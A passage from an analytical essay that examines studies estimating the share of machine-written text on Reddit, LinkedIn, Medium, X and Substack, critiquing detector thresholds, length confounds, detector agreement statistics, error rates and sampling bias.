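- **Length:** GPT-2 perplexity falls as texts get longer, even when people wrote them, so longer comments will tend to have lower perplexity anyway.
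- **Passive verbs:** The paper counts them without dividing by length, so longer comments have more.

Suppose that people wrote every comment and that the human score has a correlation of only 0.3 with log-perplexity. If both follow a bell curve, the lowest-scoring 30% will average half a standard deviation lower in log-perplexity than the rest. With millions of comments, this difference would be overwhelmingly statistically significant, even though ChatGPT wrote none of them. A simple test would be to repeat the comparison using only comments from 2021. If the low-scoring comments are again longer and more predictable, length and predictability don't confirm the label.

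Wang and colleagues also compare comments from before and after ChatGPT's release. This is less circular, because the release date doesn't depend on the detector. Relative to the change a year earlier, less active authors' comments lengthened by about three words and their log-perplexity fell by about 0.06, or 5% of a standard deviation. But the actual length of the comments hardly changed after the release. Those by less active liberal-leaning authors shortened by 3.2 words after November 2021 and by 0.2 words after November 2022. The release added three words only if the comments would otherwise have shortened again. More active authors, who wrote about 80% of the comments, had slightly higher human scores relative to the year before, which is the opposite of what chatbot use should cause.

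The other Reddit study has a milder version of the problem. In discussion forums, the comments that La Cava and colleagues flagged averaged 419 words, compared with 253 for the rest. Some of this difference comes from the detector. Longer machine text scores higher on Fast-DetectGPT, so a strict threshold catches long machine comments more easily than short ones.

Agreement between detectors can mislead in a similar way. Pew Research Center compared the open-weight Pangram detector it used with Pangram's commercial one, and they agreed on 96% of pages. Most of these were pages that both labeled human-written, which is easy to agree on when machine text is rare. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.61. If the two detectors flagged equally many pages, these figures imply that each flagged about 5% of pages, and that the other also flagged roughly six in ten of those. Their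 overall totals were close, but Pew had chosen the open detector's threshold to match the commercial one.

Measuring a whole collection, without first using a detector to divide it, gives better supporting evidence. Bestvater and colleagues found that the frequency of em dashes across all pages published after ChatGPT's release rose from 5.8 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 11.2 in 2026. Sun and colleagues found that words favored by chatbots became more common on Medium and Quora but stayed rare on Reddit, which is consistent with the shares of text that detectors flagged on each platform. People may be adopting these habits themselves, so the counts support a rise in machine-written text but don't measure how large it is.

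### Differences between platforms

Pangram's figures allow a rough comparison at similar lengths. The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop* gives the share of posts flagged as fully machine-written:

| Platform | 50–250 words | Over 250 words |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% |
| X | 9% | 29% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% |

LinkedIn is highest in both columns. Medium is far above X for shorter posts but about level with it for longer ones, and Reddit and Substack reverse order. Sun and colleagues found a fifteenfold gap between Medium and Reddit, but they compared whole articles with comments. When posts of similar length are compared in Pangram's data, the gap narrows to about ninefold for shorter posts and 2.4-fold for longer ones.

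The mix of posts and replies also affects the estimate. On Reddit, 72% of the items that Pangram scanned were replies, and it classified 98.1% of those as human. It flagged 11.6% of top-level posts. After the company controlled for length, top-level posts were still 5.25 times as likely as replies to be flagged. On LinkedIn, top-level posts were flagged more often than comments overall, but comments were slightly more likely to be flagged than posts of the same length.

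Errors are unlikely to explain the largest gaps. Pangram claims a false positive rate of 0.01%. If only 3% of LinkedIn's shorter posts were machine-written, as on Reddit, Pangram would have to be wrongly flagging about 28% of human posts on LinkedIn. A rate that high is hard to believe because Pangram flagged none of the 306 older abstracts that Karr and colleagues tested, although abstracts are a different genre. Running the detector on LinkedIn posts from before ChatGPT would measure the rate directly.

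A more plausible problem is that Pangram misses machine-written text. If 30% of Reddit's shorter posts were machine-written, Pangram would have to be missing 90% of those. It missed at least 96% of abstracts rewritten by a "humanizer", and Reddit users have more reason to disguise machine text. 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* reports that Reddit's moderators overwhelmingly oppose such text and that companies promote their products there to influence AI search tools. Disguise could explain some of the gap, but to explain all of it, nearly all machine-written posts would have to be disguised.

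The sample is another weakness, because it includes only people who installed an AI detector and agreed to share their data. Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, told 404 Media that the figures are probably a lower bound, since these people are more likely to block accounts that post machine text. But people may also install a detector because their feeds are full of machine text, which would bias the figures upward. The figures also cover only what remains after moderation, and LinkedIn says it blocks hundreds of thousands of automated comment attempts a day (Fortune, 2026).

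Medium's lead over Reddit is the best-supported difference, because Sun and colleagues also found it using another detector, an earlier period and data that didn't come from the extension's users. LinkedIn's high share has some support from Originality.ai, which classified 53.7% of 3,368 long posts as likely machine-written, but that company also sells a detector, and its posts came from only 99 influential profiles. The order of X, Substack and Reddit changes with post length, and only Pangram's sample supports it.
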